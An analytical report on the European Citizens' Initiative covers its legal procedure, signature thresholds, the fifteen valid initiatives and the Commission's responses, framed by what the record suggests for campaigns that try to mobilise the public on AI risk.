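# What the European Citizens' Initiative record suggests about mobilizing the public on AI risk

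## What is a European Citizens' Initiative, and what must it do to succeed?

The European Citizens' Initiative (ECI, or "initiative") is a formal request by at least one million EU citizens for the European Commission to propose a law. The Commission is the EU's executive and has a near-monopoly on proposing EU legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, then amend, adopt or reject what it proposes. The Lisbon Treaty created the initiative to give citizens some influence over which laws are proposed, and it has been available since 2012. By November 2026, fifteen initiatives had met all the conditions.

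Many people who campaign on the dangers of advanced AI believe that politicians will not act until voters visibly care, so they need to know what kind of appeal attracts large numbers of ordinary people. The record of these initiatives shows which causes a million people in several countries took the trouble to sign for under their legal names, and which causes fell short, whereas opinion polls record what people say they worry about when an interviewer asks.

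*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI campaigners have been making the wrong appeal, because people act on harms that are concrete and close to them, and the prospect of human extinction moves them least. The success of a videogames campaign in January 2026 suggests more specifically that concrete consumer grievances mobilise people better than warnings of catastrophe. A consumer grievance is a complaint that people have lost, or been denied, something they bought or use, such as a game that stops working when its publisher switches off the servers. A catastrophic risk, such as the one from advanced AI ("AI risk" for short), is a danger of very large, possibly irreversible harm that has not yet happened and that few people have experienced.

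Keeping hens in cages is a concrete and present harm, but nobody who signs against it has lost anything they paid for. If causes like this one draw a million signatures, that supports the essay's broad claim but not its narrower claim about consumers.

### Steps and deadlines

The European Parliament and the Council (2019), in *Regulation (EU) 2019/788*, laid down the current procedure, which has applied since January 2020.

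| Step | Who acts | Longest time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on registration | Commission | 2 months (about 4 if the organisers get a chance to amend) |
| Start of collection | Organisers | 6 months after registration |
| Collection of signatures | Organisers | 12 months |
| Delivery to national authorities | Organisers | 3 months |
| Verification | National authorities | 3 months |
| Submission to the Commission | Organisers | 3 months after the last national certificate |
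| Meeting with the organisers | Commission | 1 month after submission |
| Public hearing | Parliament | 3 months after submission |
| Reply | Commission | 6 months after it publishes the valid initiative |

A campaign that used all the time allowed would take almost three years from requesting registration to receiving the reply. The European Economic and Social Committee's *European Citizens' Initiative Guide* tells organisers to expect at least three years, including preparation. They can shorten this by ending collection as soon as they think they have enough signatures.

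An initiative needs at least seven organisers, who must all be EU citizens old enough to vote in European elections and must live in at least seven different member states. Members of the European Parliament may join but do not count towards the seven. The organisers write a title of up to 100 characters and a statement of objectives of up to 1,100, not counting spaces, and signatories see both on the form. This official text leaves only about 200 words for framing, meaning how a campaign presents what is wrong, who is harmed, who is to blame and what should be done. Campaigners can still frame their cause as they like in videos and speeches.

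The organisers must also declare every sponsor who gives more than €500 and update that information at least every two months. The Commission gives them no money, but it translates the initiative's title and objectives into all the EU's official languages and runs a free online system for collecting signatures.

These requirements are much more demanding than those for a petition to the European Parliament, which people often confuse with an initiative. One person can submit a petition, and it needs no minimum number of supporters. According to the European Commission's guidance for organisers, petitions concern existing EU activities and cannot request proposals for new laws, which is the purpose of an initiative.

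### Registration, and the "Save Europe Act"

Organisers can start collecting signatures only after the Commission has registered the initiative. Registration is a legal check and does not imply that the Commission approves of the cause. Once the organisers have shown that their group meets the rules, the Commission must register the initiative unless it is manifestly outside the Commission's powers to propose a law, manifestly abusive, frivolous or vexatious, or manifestly contrary to the EU's values and Charter of Fundamental Rights. Because any such fault must be manifest, the bar for registration is low.

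Most of the trouble has been over whether a demand falls within the Commission's powers. Between 2012 and 2019 the Commission refused about a quarter of registration requests, according to the European Economic and Social Committee. Since 2020 it has had to warn organisers when their demand falls outside its powers and let them amend it, and it can register part of an initiative if the rest does not qualify. Refusals have become rare. EU Reporter noted in *European Citizens' Initiative* that the September 2025 rejection of an initiative on the ethics of election candidates was only the second under the new rules. Agence Europe (2025) reported in *European Commission rejects ECI registration calling for initiatives on ethics* that the Commission refused because the organisers had asked for a recommendation to member states and political parties, whereas an initiative must seek a legal act.

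The courts have interpreted "legal act" broadly. When the Commission refused to register "Stop TTIP", a campaign against a trade agreement with the United States, the organisers sued. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, held that the term covers a decision to open negotiations on an international agreement. Citizens can therefore use an initiative to seek action on a treaty as well as on a directive or regulation.

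The "Save Europe Act" instead failed the values test for registration. Its organisers, led by the far-right activists Eva Vlaardingerbroek and Martin Sellner, filed their request on 8 June 2026. They wanted a temporary moratorium on new "non-Western" immigration, including study and family-reunification visas. They also wanted the "remigration" of people staying illegally, rejected asylum seekers and other categories of non-European migrants they considered a serious burden. The Commission sent a preliminary assessment on 24 June, received the organisers' comments five days later and refused registration on 22 July.

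The organisers had argued that "non-Western" referred only to migration from outside the EU, and that the EU's treaties oblige it to respect national identities. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1922* (European Commission, 2026) rejected both arguments. The Commission reasoned that every objective started from the moratorium, which sorted people by ethnic, cultural or civilisational origin rather than by any criterion of migration management, and so discriminated on grounds of race and ethnic origin, which the Charter forbids. It relied on an April 2026 judgment against Hungary to conclude that the treaties protect national identity only where it is consistent with the EU's founding values. The organisers had no right to redraft, because the law allows this only when an initiative's sole problem is that it falls outside the Commission's powers.

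The law professor Alberto Alemanno (2026) calls this the first refusal to rest on values. He thinks the Commission has the stronger legal case but sees a political downside in giving the organisers an adversary. Registration would instead have given them an official platform, translations and a collection system. The organisers have announced a legal challenge. The Commission's notice of the refusal, *Commission concludes eligibility checks for two European citizens' initiatives* (2026), also announced the registration of "Stop Killing The Internet", whose organisers want online identity and age checks to remain voluntary.

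### What a signatory must give

Once collection opens, people can sign on paper or through the Commission's online system. Only EU nationals may sign, wherever they live. The minimum age is 18 in most countries, 17 in Greece and 16 in six others.

Signing an initiative requires more personal data than the name and email address a typical online petition takes, because national authorities must be able to check that each signatory exists and is eligible. According to the European Commission's *Summary of the rules*, nationals of nine member states, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, give their full name, home address and date of birth. Nationals of the other eighteen, including Italy, Spain and Poland, give their full name and a personal identification number or the number of an identity document. An Italian signing at a street stall therefore needs to have an identity card or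 passport with them. In 21 countries, people can use a national electronic identity instead, which saves some typing if they already have one. An error in the data can void the signature.

These demands may put people off, but there is little direct evidence that they do. The European Commission (2019) presented a study of the data requirements that found no particular concern in most member states. Where people did object, they objected mainly to giving an identification number, and their willingness to give it depended on how much they trusted whoever was collecting it. These findings describe attitudes and do not show how many people abandon the form halfway.

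Because of this extra effort, a million signatures on an initiative represent more commitment than a million clicks on a petition site, and the two totals are not comparable. The effort also means that a popular cause can fail for practical reasons, such as too few volunteers with paper forms, so a low total is weak evidence that the framing was at fault.

Organisers also get less contact information than a petition site would give them. The signature form must not ask for an email address. Organisers can ask for one separately, with the signatory's explicit consent, but must tell people that their right to sign does not depend on providing it. A group hoping to turn a million signatories into a lasting movement can therefore contact only those who agreed.

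### A million signatures, seven national thresholds

The signatures must also come from more than one place. At least a quarter of the member states must each reach a national threshold, and a quarter of 27, rounded up, is seven. The threshold for a country is its number of seats in the European Parliament multiplied by the total number of seats, which is now 720:

- Germany has 96 seats, so it needs 96 × 720 = 69,120 signatures.
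- Malta has 6 seats, so it needs 6 × 720 = 4,320 signatures.

Small countries have more European Parliament seats per head than large ones, so a campaign must persuade a larger share of the public to reach the threshold in a small country. Germany has well over a hundred times Malta's population but needs only sixteen times as many signatures. Each signature counts toward the total for the signatory's country of nationality, so a Lithuanian living in Ireland counts for Lithuania. The thresholds are based on the number of seats at the time of registration.

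The thresholds are low compared with the million signatures required. The seven smallest (Malta, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Estonia, Latvia, Slovenia and Lithuania) add up to 38,880, and even the seven largest add up to only 310,320. Signatures from countries that miss their threshold still count towards the million. An initiative could in principle succeed with 969,040 signatures from one large country and 30,960 from the six countries with the lowest thresholds. The rule ensures some support in seven countries, but a valid initiative may still get most of its signatures from one or two national campaigns.

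During collection, the organisers or the online system show the public a count of reported signatures. National authorities then check the forms and certify how many signatures are valid. They may use random sampling and need not authenticate the signatures on paper forms. Only these verified signatures count legally. Some signatures are always rejected, so sensible organisers collect well over a million. An initiative is valid when it has at least a million verified signatures, meets the national thresholds in at least seven member states, and has been submitted to the Commission with its certificates.

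### A duty to answer, but not to legislate

The organisers of a valid initiative get a meeting with the Commission, a public hearing in Parliament and a reply. The reply is a formal communication setting out the Commission's legal and political conclusions, what action it will take, if any, and why. After the hearing, Parliament assesses how much political support the initiative has and may hold a debate. The "Stop Destroying Videogames" initiative reached the Commission in January 2026. It had its hearing in April, a debate in the full Parliament in May and its reply on 16 June, as Geek Native (2026) reported in *European Commission rejects petition to stop publishers killing video games*.

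The Commission does not have to propose a law. The leading case is *Puppinck* (C-418/18 P). The organisers of "One of Us" had collected the required million signatures for an end to EU funding of activities that involve the destruction of human embryos, and in May 2014 the Commission replied that it would take no action. The organisers asked the General Court to annul that reply, arguing that the Commission had to submit a proposal. They lost in 2018 and lost their appeal on 19 December 2019.

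In its *Judgment in Case C-418/18 P Puppinck and Others v Commission*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2019) held that a successful initiative does not oblige the Commission to make a proposal. The Court noted that the Treaty on European Union lets citizens "invite" the Commission to make one, and that the rules on initiatives refer to the action it intends to take "if any". It also reasoned that the initiative gives citizens a right comparable to that of Parliament and the Council, which can themselves only request a proposal. The Court rejected the organisers' objection that this left the initiative without effect, holding that the initiative's particular value lies in the chance to open a debate inside the EU institutions, not in a guaranteed outcome.

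*The Commission's 'Communication' on a Successful European Citizens' Initiative* (Vogiatzis, 2020) recounts another argument from Advocate General Bobek, who had advised the Court. The Commission must register almost any initiative that is not manifestly outside its powers. Bobek reasoned that lawmakers would hardly have made registration so easy if every initiative that gathered a million signatures then bound the Commission to act.

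The Commission had argued before the General Court that its reply was beyond judicial review, as Parliament's decision on how to handle an admissible petition is, but the judges refused to treat the two alike. Organisers can therefore challenge a reply in court, but the judges will look mainly at whether the reasons are sufficient and whether the Commission made a manifest error. In "One of Us", the Commission had relied on a World Health Organization publication to conclude that EU funding of safe health services, including abortion, helped to reduce unsafe abortions and maternal deaths, and the Court found no manifest error in that. Vogiatzis expects annulments to be rare, since the Commission tends to explain itself at length. The Commission still tells organisers in its guidance that a decision not to act "is not subject to an appeal procedure", which is hard to reconcile with the ruling.

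*Puppinck* arose under the original 2011 rules, but the Commission keeps its discretion under the 2019 Regulation. That Regulation extended the Commission's time to reply from three months to six and began requiring it to give a timetable for any action it promises. Brandt (2026), in *From Petition to Policy*, describes the result as a procedural right to be heard with no right to obtain legislation.

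Vogiatzis accepts that the Court read the law correctly but thinks the Commission could be bolder within it. Parliament and the Council could still amend or reject any proposal that began as an initiative, so forwarding a suitable one wouldn't commit them to passing it. But repeated refusals may wear out the people the initiative was meant to draw in.

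## How many initiatives have reached a million signatures?

Fifteen of the about 136 initiatives that the Commission had registered since 2012 had become valid by 12 November 2026. The fifteenth asks the EU to suspend its Association Agreement with Israel, which covers trade and political ties, over human rights violations. It had 1,117,104 verified signatures and met the national threshold in 12 countries, according to The Brussels Times' *EU faces pressure to suspend Israel trade deal after landmark petition* (2026).

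### From request to valid initiative

Most initiatives that fail do so after registration. By February 2024, the Commission had received 134 requests for registration and registered 110 initiatives, ten of which were valid (European Commission, 2024). Refusals were common only at the start. The Commission had refused 22 requests by March 2018, 20 of them in the first three years (European Commission, 2018). It refused one between 2020 and 2023. The refusals over election candidates' ethics and the "Save Europe Act" followed in 2025 and 2026.

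The total of 136 combines two official sources. The European Commission's *ECI Network Meet up Presentation January 2026* (2026) gives 126 registered initiatives, and Commission notices add ten more between February and October. *Ongoing ECIs*, a list kept by campaigners for the instrument at citizens-initiative.eu, had 128 entries on 15 October 2026. It omits four initiatives that had not begun collecting, and it counts double registrations once, which probably accounts for the remaining difference. Of the listed initiatives, 100 had closed, 11 were still open, and organisers had withdrawn 17.

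Published success rates differ because people count different things. *15 years of the European Citizens' Initiative*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, counted 12 successes out of 127 initiatives in March 2026, including only those that had received a reply. In *With fewer than 10% answered*, the Euronews journalist Soler quoted Alemanno's figure of 14 out of 121, or nearly 12%, in August 2025.

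On the latest figures, 15 of the 136 registered initiatives (11%) have become valid. That understates the chances, because about 15 of the 136 are still collecting signatures or have yet to start. Of the 100 that reached the end of their collection period, 15% became valid, which is the fairer base rate for a campaign that intends to see the process through.

The success rate depends partly on whether withdrawals count as failures. Some organisers gave up with very few signatures, such as a group concerned with judicial precedent that had 291. Others had better reasons, such as the organisers of a bee-protection initiative who withdrew it to join "Save Bees and Farmers", which succeeded. Counting all 17 withdrawals as failures lowers the rate to 13%.

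### The fifteen

The table gives the year organisers submitted each initiative to the Commission. A dash means the campaigners' list has no separate reported count. The total for the cohesion policy initiative is the difference between the running totals in the European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *ECI Forum Infographic June 2024* (2024) and *ECI Infographic 2025* (2025).

| Initiative | Year | Reported | Verified | Removed | Countries over threshold |
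|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right2Water (water as a human right) | 2013 | 1,880,457 | about 1,660,000 | 12% | 13 |
| One of Us (embryos) | 2014 | 1,896,852 | about 1,700,000 | 10% | 18 |
| Stop Vivisection (animal experiments) | 2015 | 1,326,807 | 1,173,130 | 12% | 10 |
| Ban Glyphosate (a weedkiller) | 2017 | 1,320,517 | 1,070,865 | 19% | 22 |
| Minority SafePack (national minorities) | 2020 | – | about 1,125,000 | – | 11 |
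| End the Cage Age (farm animals) | 2020 | – | 1,397,113 | – | 18 |
| Save Bees and Farmers (pesticides) | 2022 | – | 1,054,973 | – | 11 |
| Stop Finning (shark fins) | 2023 | – | about 1,120,000 | – | 15 |
| Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics (animal testing) | 2023 | 1,413,383 | 1,217,916 | 14% | 21 |
| Fur Free Europe (fur farming) | 2023 | – | 1,502,319 | – | 18 |
| Cohesion policy (regional cultures) | 2025 | – | 1,269,351 | – | 8 |
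| My Voice, My Choice (abortion) | 2025 | 1,213,343 | 1,124,513 | 7% | 19 |
| Ban on conversion practices | 2025 | 1,245,839 | 1,128,063 | 9% | 11 |
| Stop Destroying Videogames | 2026 | 1,448,270 | 1,294,188 | 11% | 24 |
| Suspension of the EU–Israel agreement | 2026 | 1,300,129 | 1,117,104 | 14% | 12 |

"One of Us" has the most verified signatures, nearly 1.7 million according to The European Conservative's *15 Years of EU Citizens’ Initiative*. The videogames initiative ranks fifth, but it met the threshold in more countries than any other.

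### What verification removes

The organisers of the videogames initiative reported 1,448,270 signatures. The European Commission's *14th valid initiative ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’ submitted to the Commission for examination* (2026) gives a verified total of 1,294,188, so national authorities removed 154,082, or about one in nine.

That is a typical loss. "My Voice, My Choice" had the smallest loss in the table, based on the verified total in the European Commission's *12th valid initiative ‘My Voice, My Choice’* (2025). The conversion practices initiative lost slightly more, according to the European Commission's *13th valid initiative ‘Ban on conversion practices in the EU’* (2025). The cosmetics initiative lost about twice as large a share as "My Voice, My Choice", based on the closing count in PETA UK's *History in the Making! European Citizens’ Initiative Closes With 1,413,383 Signatures*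 and the verified count in the European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics*.

The 19% for "Ban Glyphosate" probably overstates the share of signatures that authorities rejected. Its organisers submitted validated signatures from 22 member states, and some signatures from other states may not have been checked.

Leaving that case aside, verification has removed between 7% and 14% of signatures. At a 14% loss, an initiative needs about 1.16 million reported signatures to be left with a million. The organisers of the EU–Israel initiative aimed for 1.5 million to have a much wider margin, according to Globes' *Petition revives threat to Israel-EU trade*. They closed early, in July 2026, with 1.3 million, which was enough.

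### Past a million, but not valid

At least two other initiatives seem to have passed a million reported signatures without becoming valid. The better documented is "Stop Cruelty Stop Slaughter", which called for incentives to produce plant proteins and cultivated meat and the gradual closure of all animal farms, according to the European Commission's *Commission registers two new European citizens' initiatives* (2024). Signature collection ended on 24 September 2025. The campaigners' list gives it 1,224,889 signatures, while the European Commission put the reported total at more than 1.3 million.

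Verification began on 20 November 2025. Verification and submission are each limited to three months, so a valid initiative should have reached the Commission by about the end of May 2026. This one evidently did not, since the EU–Israel initiative became number fifteen in November. The Commission has not given a reason in its notices.

The case is best treated as unresolved until someone publishes the national certificates. Too many signatures may have failed verification, but the authorities would have had to remove more than 18% of the lower count, or 23% of the higher one, and no initiative in the table clearly lost that much. The signatures may also have come from too few countries, or the organisers may have let the deadline pass. The case does show that about a million people were willing to support a very radical demand about farming.

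The other case is older. In its report on 2020 to 2023, the European Commission listed two initiatives that had passed verification but had not yet been submitted. One was the cohesion policy initiative, which its organisers submitted in 2025. The other has never become valid. It is probably "Stop Extremism", which closed in 2018 under the original rules, when organisers had no deadline for submission.

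If both are counted, at least seventeen initiatives have reported a million signatures. This also explains why Globes wrote in 2026 of sixteen earlier successes, when only fourteen initiatives were valid.

### Most initiatives end far below a million

The campaigners' list gives a usable signature count for 76 of the 100 closed initiatives.

| Signatures at closing | Initiatives |
|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 27 |
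| 10,000 to 99,999 | 20 |
| 100,000 to 299,999 | 11 |
| 300,000 to 999,999 | 3 |
| A million or more | 15 |

Among initiatives with a usable count, the median is about 65,500 signatures, less than 7% of the million required. The true median may be lower, because most of the initiatives without a usable count are obscure ones from the early years. If all of those ended with very few signatures, the median would be closer to 13,600.

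Six successful initiatives collected 58% of the 13.3 million signatures that organisers reported between January 2020 and February 2026, according to the Forum's February 2026 infographic.

Of the 18 initiatives in the table that passed 300,000 signatures, 15 reached a million. One likely reason is that a campaign able to find 300,000 people willing to give their identity details already has the volunteers, member organisations or online following to find the rest. Publicity may also attract more publicity as the total nears a million. Organisers who can see that they will fall short have little reason to keep spending, because an initiative with 900,000 signatures gets no hearing and no reply.

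Many initiatives collected few signatures, but this is weak evidence about their framing, since few people may ever have seen the message. Initiatives that came close to a million are more informative, because hundreds of thousands of people clearly saw them.

"End the Slaughter Age" came closest, with 844,650 signatures when it closed in June 2023. It was about 155,000 short of a million, so it failed before verification. For about nine months of its year, it competed for attention with "Fur Free Europe", which stopped collecting early, on 1 March 2023, and had 1.5 million signatures verified. Many animal-protection supporters could have signed both, so the difference suggests, but doesn't prove, that a narrower demand was easier to support.

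"Stop Fake Food", a campaign for clear labels showing where food comes from, closed in September 2025 with 799,301 signatures, about 200,000 short of the million required. It was one of the largest campaigns ever run on behalf of consumers. The third initiative in the gap, on taxing great wealth, collected 357,155.

### Has success become more common?

Recent results look much better than earlier ones. The European Economic and Social Committee's *One million voices, one European space* reports that four initiatives passed a million signatures in 2025. It does not name them, but the initiatives on abortion, conversion practices, videogames and animal slaughter all closed between April and September of that year and each reported more than a million. All except the one on animal slaughter became valid.

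The table below groups initiatives by year of registration, which is fairer than counting successes by year because some organisers waited years before submitting. It leaves out initiatives that are still collecting signatures or have yet to start, and counts withdrawals as failures. It uses the Commission's registration totals, so it includes a few double registrations.

| Registered | Finished | Valid | Success rate |
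|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2019 | 70 | 8 | 11% |
| 2020–2023 | 37 | 3 | 8% |
| 2024 onwards | 14 | 4 | 29% |

The jump is based on four successes. If the chance of success had stayed at its pre-2024 level of about 10%, four or more of fourteen initiatives would still succeed about one time in twenty. Even that figure overstates the evidence for a rise, because it is tempting to place the dividing line just before a run of successes.

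Initiatives have done well before. Three of the first eight claimed a million signatures when their time ran out in November 2013, EU Reporter noted. Organisers then submitted only one more valid initiative between the spring of 2015 and the end of 2019.

The recent successes did not come from a surge in attempts either. Soler reported in August 2025 that registrations had been falling since 2019. Registrations have since picked up, with twelve in 2026 by early October, but nearly all of those initiatives are still collecting signatures or have yet to begin.

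Initiatives registered between 2020 and 2023 did slightly worse than their predecessors, which casts doubt on the easier rules that took effect in 2020 as an explanation. PISM points out that these rules let organisers choose when their twelve months begin, so they can line up partners and publicity first. The pandemic may have hidden some of the benefit by keeping volunteers off the streets, although the EU temporarily extended the deadlines to compensate.

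The causes themselves may matter more. Abortion, conversion practices, videogames and the war in Gaza each had a large, engaged public before signature collection began. It is hard to tell from so few cases whether that advantage will last, and a new campaign would be unwise to plan on a 29% chance of success.

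## What did the Commission do with the successful initiatives?

The Commission has replied to fourteen of the fifteen valid initiatives, and none has yet produced the law its organisers mainly wanted. Two led to EU legislation that met some of their demands. In response to a third, "End the Cage Age", the Commission promised to propose a full ban and then missed its own deadline. Most of the others received a refusal, a study or a non-binding measure.

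| Initiative | Main demand | Reply | Change in EU law since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right2Water | Make water a human right and keep water services out of liberalisation | March 2014: no such law, but a consultation on drinking water | Concessions Directive leaves water out; new Drinking Water Directive (2020) |
| One of Us | End EU funding of activities that destroy human embryos | May 2014: refused | None |
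| Stop Vivisection | Repeal the directive on animal experiments and ban them | June 2015: refused, with support for alternatives | None |
| Ban Glyphosate | Ban the weedkiller and reform safety assessment | December 2017: no ban, but new transparency rules | Regulation 2019/1381 |
| Minority SafePack | Nine measures to protect national minorities | January 2021: refused all nine | None |
| End the Cage Age | Ban cages for farm animals | June 2021: ban to be proposed by end of 2023 | None; first proposal expected December 2026 |
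| Save Bees and Farmers | Phase out synthetic pesticides by 2035 | April 2023: no new proposal; two pending laws would do | One pending law adopted, the other withdrawn |
| Stop Finning | Ban trade in detached shark fins | July 2023: impact assessment | New customs codes; no ban |
| Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics | Legislate for an end to animal testing | July 2023: a non-legislative roadmap | None; roadmap came out in June 2026 |
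| Fur Free Europe | Ban fur farming and sales of farmed fur | December 2023: scientific opinion, then a decision by March 2026 | None by spring 2026 |
| Cohesion policy | Protect regions with distinct cultures in EU regional funding | 2025: refused | None |
| My Voice, My Choice | An EU fund to widen access to safe abortion | February 2026: countries may use an existing fund | None |
| Ban on conversion practices | A binding EU ban | May 2026: a non-binding recommendation in 2027 | None |
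| Stop Destroying Videogames | Keep games playable after publishers end support | June 2026: rejected the demand | None |
| Suspension of the EU–Israel agreement | Suspend the agreement | Due around May 2027 | – |

The number of signatures has had little to do with the outcome. "One of Us" has the highest verified total and got nothing, while "Ban Glyphosate" has one of the lowest and led to a regulation. Parliament's support has not been decisive either. Parliament endorsed Minority SafePack in December 2020, but the Commission rejected all the initiative's proposals the following month. Boyadjieva concludes in *European Citizens' Initiatives* that the Commission responds less to an initiative's democratic weight than to how well it fits the institutions' existing priorities.

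Brandt reaches a similar view from the Commission's first ten replies, which she sorts into three patterns. In "policy alignment", the demand fits something the Commission is already working on, and part of it becomes law. Under "constitutional and competence limits", the Commission rejects the demand because the EU lacks the power to act or because the subject is ethically divisive. Under "temporal deferral", it orders studies and consultations, which satisfy its duty to respond while delaying a decision.

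### Demands that fitted existing plans

Right2Water, a campaign led by trade unions, affected EU law twice. In 2013 the EU was negotiating the Concessions Directive, which governs how public authorities hand services over to outside operators. The organisers wanted water excluded from any liberalisation, the Commission had its own concerns about this, and the final directive excluded water services. Brandt dates that decision to 2013, before the Commission had replied to the initiative, so the formal procedure cannot have contributed to it, though the publicity around the campaign may have.

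The second effect, a new drinking water directive, did come through the procedure. Transport & Environment's *New citizens’ tool in EU decision-making* reported at the time that the Commission, in its reply, declined to recognise a human right to water in law but announced a public consultation that could lead to changes to drinking water rules. The Commission proposed the directive in 2018 and called it a direct follow-up to Right2Water. Parliament and the Council adopted it in December 2020, seven years after the organisers submitted their signatures. The directive names the initiative and contains measures to improve access to water, particularly for vulnerable and marginalised groups.

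The revision had other causes besides Right2Water. *The impact of direct democracy on policy change*, a study of what six initiatives achieved, notes that Parliament kept the subject on the agenda after 2014. The Commission also cited the United Nations' 2015 Sustainable Development Goals as a reason for the revision. The EU might therefore have updated its rules without Right2Water, though perhaps with less about access to water.

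The Commission rejected the ban that "Ban Glyphosate" demanded. It relied on the EU's food safety and chemicals agencies, which had concluded that glyphosate could not be classified as a carcinogen. It also noted that national governments, not the EU, authorise the individual products that contain glyphosate. The Commission renewed glyphosate's approval, but for five years instead of the maximum fifteen.

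The Commission did accept the organisers' complaint that the public could not see the evidence behind such decisions. Regulation 2019/1381, which became law about eighteen months after the reply, now requires the EU's food safety bodies to publish the studies that companies submit to them. It applies to the whole food chain, not just glyphosate.

Boyadjieva says that the Commission took up a secondary part of each demand and set aside the main legislative request. This fits the glyphosate case but is a little too harsh about the response to Right2Water, whose organisers had asked for universal access to water as well as a ban on liberalisation.

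Brandt also describes the targets for reducing pesticide use in the Commission's Farm to Fork strategy for greener food production as an indirect success of the glyphosate campaign. But the strategy is not binding, and the regulation that would have made pesticide cuts compulsory never passed, so the targets should not count as a change in law.

### Refusals

The Commission refused "One of Us", "Stop Vivisection", Minority SafePack and the cohesion policy initiative. The first three make up Brandt's second pattern. The Commission replied to the fourth too late for her study to include it.

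The organisers of "Stop Vivisection" wanted the EU to repeal its 2010 directive on animals used in science and to ban experiments on them. The Commission replied that the directive already aimed to end animal testing once science allowed it. It offered stricter enforcement of the existing rules on replacing, reducing and refining animal experiments, and more support for alternative methods. In 2016 it held a scientific conference on the subject. The directive stayed as it was, and the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found no fault with the response.

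Minority SafePack took much longer to reach the same result. The Commission first refused to register it, claiming that its demands lay outside the EU's powers. Ilia's *Casting Votes into the Void* describes the Commission as the only judge of whether a subject is suitable for an initiative, but here the General Court overruled it, and the Commission registered the initiative in 2017. In 2021 the Commission rejected all nine proposals. It argued that the EU lacked the power to adopt some of them and that existing policies already served the purpose of others. The organisers sued again and lost, first in the General Court in 2022 and then in the Court of Justice in 2025, more than a decade after they had started.

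Brandt's label for this pattern puts too much weight on legal limits. The EU has the power to repeal its directive on animal experiments and to decide what research it funds. The Commission turned down "One of Us" because it thought existing law struck the right balance between scientific freedom, ethical standards and human dignity. According to Boyadjieva, it also refused the cohesion policy initiative on the ground that existing EU measures were adequate. A lack of power explained part of the refusal only in the case of Minority SafePack.

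In all four cases, the Commission considered the current rules good enough. This was a political judgement that a later Commission could revise. One already has to some extent on animal testing, where the cosmetics initiative obtained a formal plan to phase out some of the tests that "Stop Vivisection" had opposed eight years earlier.

### Studies and delay

The organisers of "Save Bees and Farmers" asked for an 80% cut in synthetic pesticides by 2030 and a complete phase-out by 2035. In April 2023 the Commission welcomed the initiative but said that two laws it had already proposed would address these concerns. Parliament and the Council adopted one of them, the Nature Restoration Regulation, in June 2024. The other, a regulation on pesticides, mattered more to the organisers, but Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced its withdrawal in February 2024.

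Brandt classifies this case as deferral, although the demand had fitted the Commission's plans until those plans changed. She classifies "End the Cage Age" as alignment, although the Commission had not produced the proposal it promised. The Commission favoured both demands while it was pursuing its Farm to Fork strategy, and both were set back when its priorities changed. Her alignment and deferral patterns therefore partly describe the same process at different dates. Fitting existing plans helps an initiative only if those plans last long enough to become law.

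For "Stop Finning", the Commission began an impact assessment and a consultation. In September 2024 it also created 13 customs codes for shark products so that authorities can track the trade in fins, a technical change it could make by itself. It had not proposed a ban by March 2026, according to The Good Lobby (2026), a nonprofit that helps citizens' groups influence the EU. The Good Lobby is advising the shark campaigners on how to challenge the Commission's handling of their initiative, so it is not a neutral source.

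The cosmetics organisers wanted a legislative plan for ending animal testing. The Commission argued that its laws on cosmetics and chemicals already covered the matter and that pending court cases made it too early to revise them. It promised a roadmap without new legislation, more research funding and talks with interested groups. It presented the roadmap, which covers animal tests in chemical safety assessments, on 1 June 2026, nearly three years after its reply. The Commission did what it had promised, which was less than the organisers wanted.

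In response to "Fur Free Europe", the Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority for a scientific opinion on the welfare of animals farmed for fur. It said it would then assess the economic and social effects of possible measures and announce by March 2026 what it would do. The authority published its opinion on 30 July 2025, and the Commission repeated the March date in *Follow-up to the successful ECI ‘Fur Free Europe’* (2025).

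Meanwhile, the organisers complained that the Commission was shutting them out. By their account, reported in The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman takes Commission to task over fur farming initiative*, the Commission held three closed workshops with fur industry representatives in September 2025 while ignoring civil society's requests for meetings. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to answer the organisers' request for a meeting and to address their concerns about balanced involvement and the use of evidence. March passed without a decision. Olivér Várhelyi, the commissioner responsible for animal welfare, told members of Parliament that the announcement would come in April, according to Humane World for Animals. The animal-protection organisation OIPA reported that there was still no official proposal or clear direction after the postponement.

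### The cage promise goes to court

"End the Cage Age" has received the most favourable reply of any initiative. On 30 June 2021, the Commission announced that by the end of 2023 it would propose a ban on cages for all the species the initiative covered. It completed an impact assessment and a public consultation but made no proposal by that deadline.

In November 2023 the organisers asked the Commission whether it still intended to act and, if so, when, and requested access to its file on the initiative. The Commission replied on 5 February 2024 that it did intend to act but had to continue its preparatory work and consultations, particularly with the farming sector. It gave no new date and refused access to the file. The organisers took the Commission to the General Court that March, in case T-151/24.

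The End the Cage Age campaign won its main point in the General Court on 25 November 2026. The Commission must set out a timeline for any action it intends to take on an initiative. The Court held that this duty continues for as long as the Commission says it still plans to act, so it must replace a timeline that has run out (Court of Justice of the European Union, *European citizens’ initiative ‘End the Cage Age’*, 2026). The judges reasoned that without a current timeline, Parliament cannot assess whether the Commission is keeping its word, and citizens cannot take an informed part in the debate.

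The organisers lost their claim for access to the file. The right they invoked, in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, does not cover the preparation of general measures such as a reply to an initiative or a draft law. Apelblat (2026), in *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'*, thinks they would probably have succeeded under the EU's ordinary law on access to documents.

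*The European Court of Justice rules that the European Commission failed* (Byrne, 2026) describes the ruling as the first of its kind. It gives organisers a way to challenge open-ended delay, which they could not do before. The organisers of "Fur Free Europe" might be able to use the same argument if the Commission misses another date while still saying it will act.

But the judgment concerns the timeline and does not oblige the Commission to propose a ban. The duty lasts only while the Commission intends to act, so the Commission could presumably end it by openly abandoning the plan, though that would do some political damage. Future Commissions may also respond by promising less. The losing side has until about early February 2027 to appeal on points of law.

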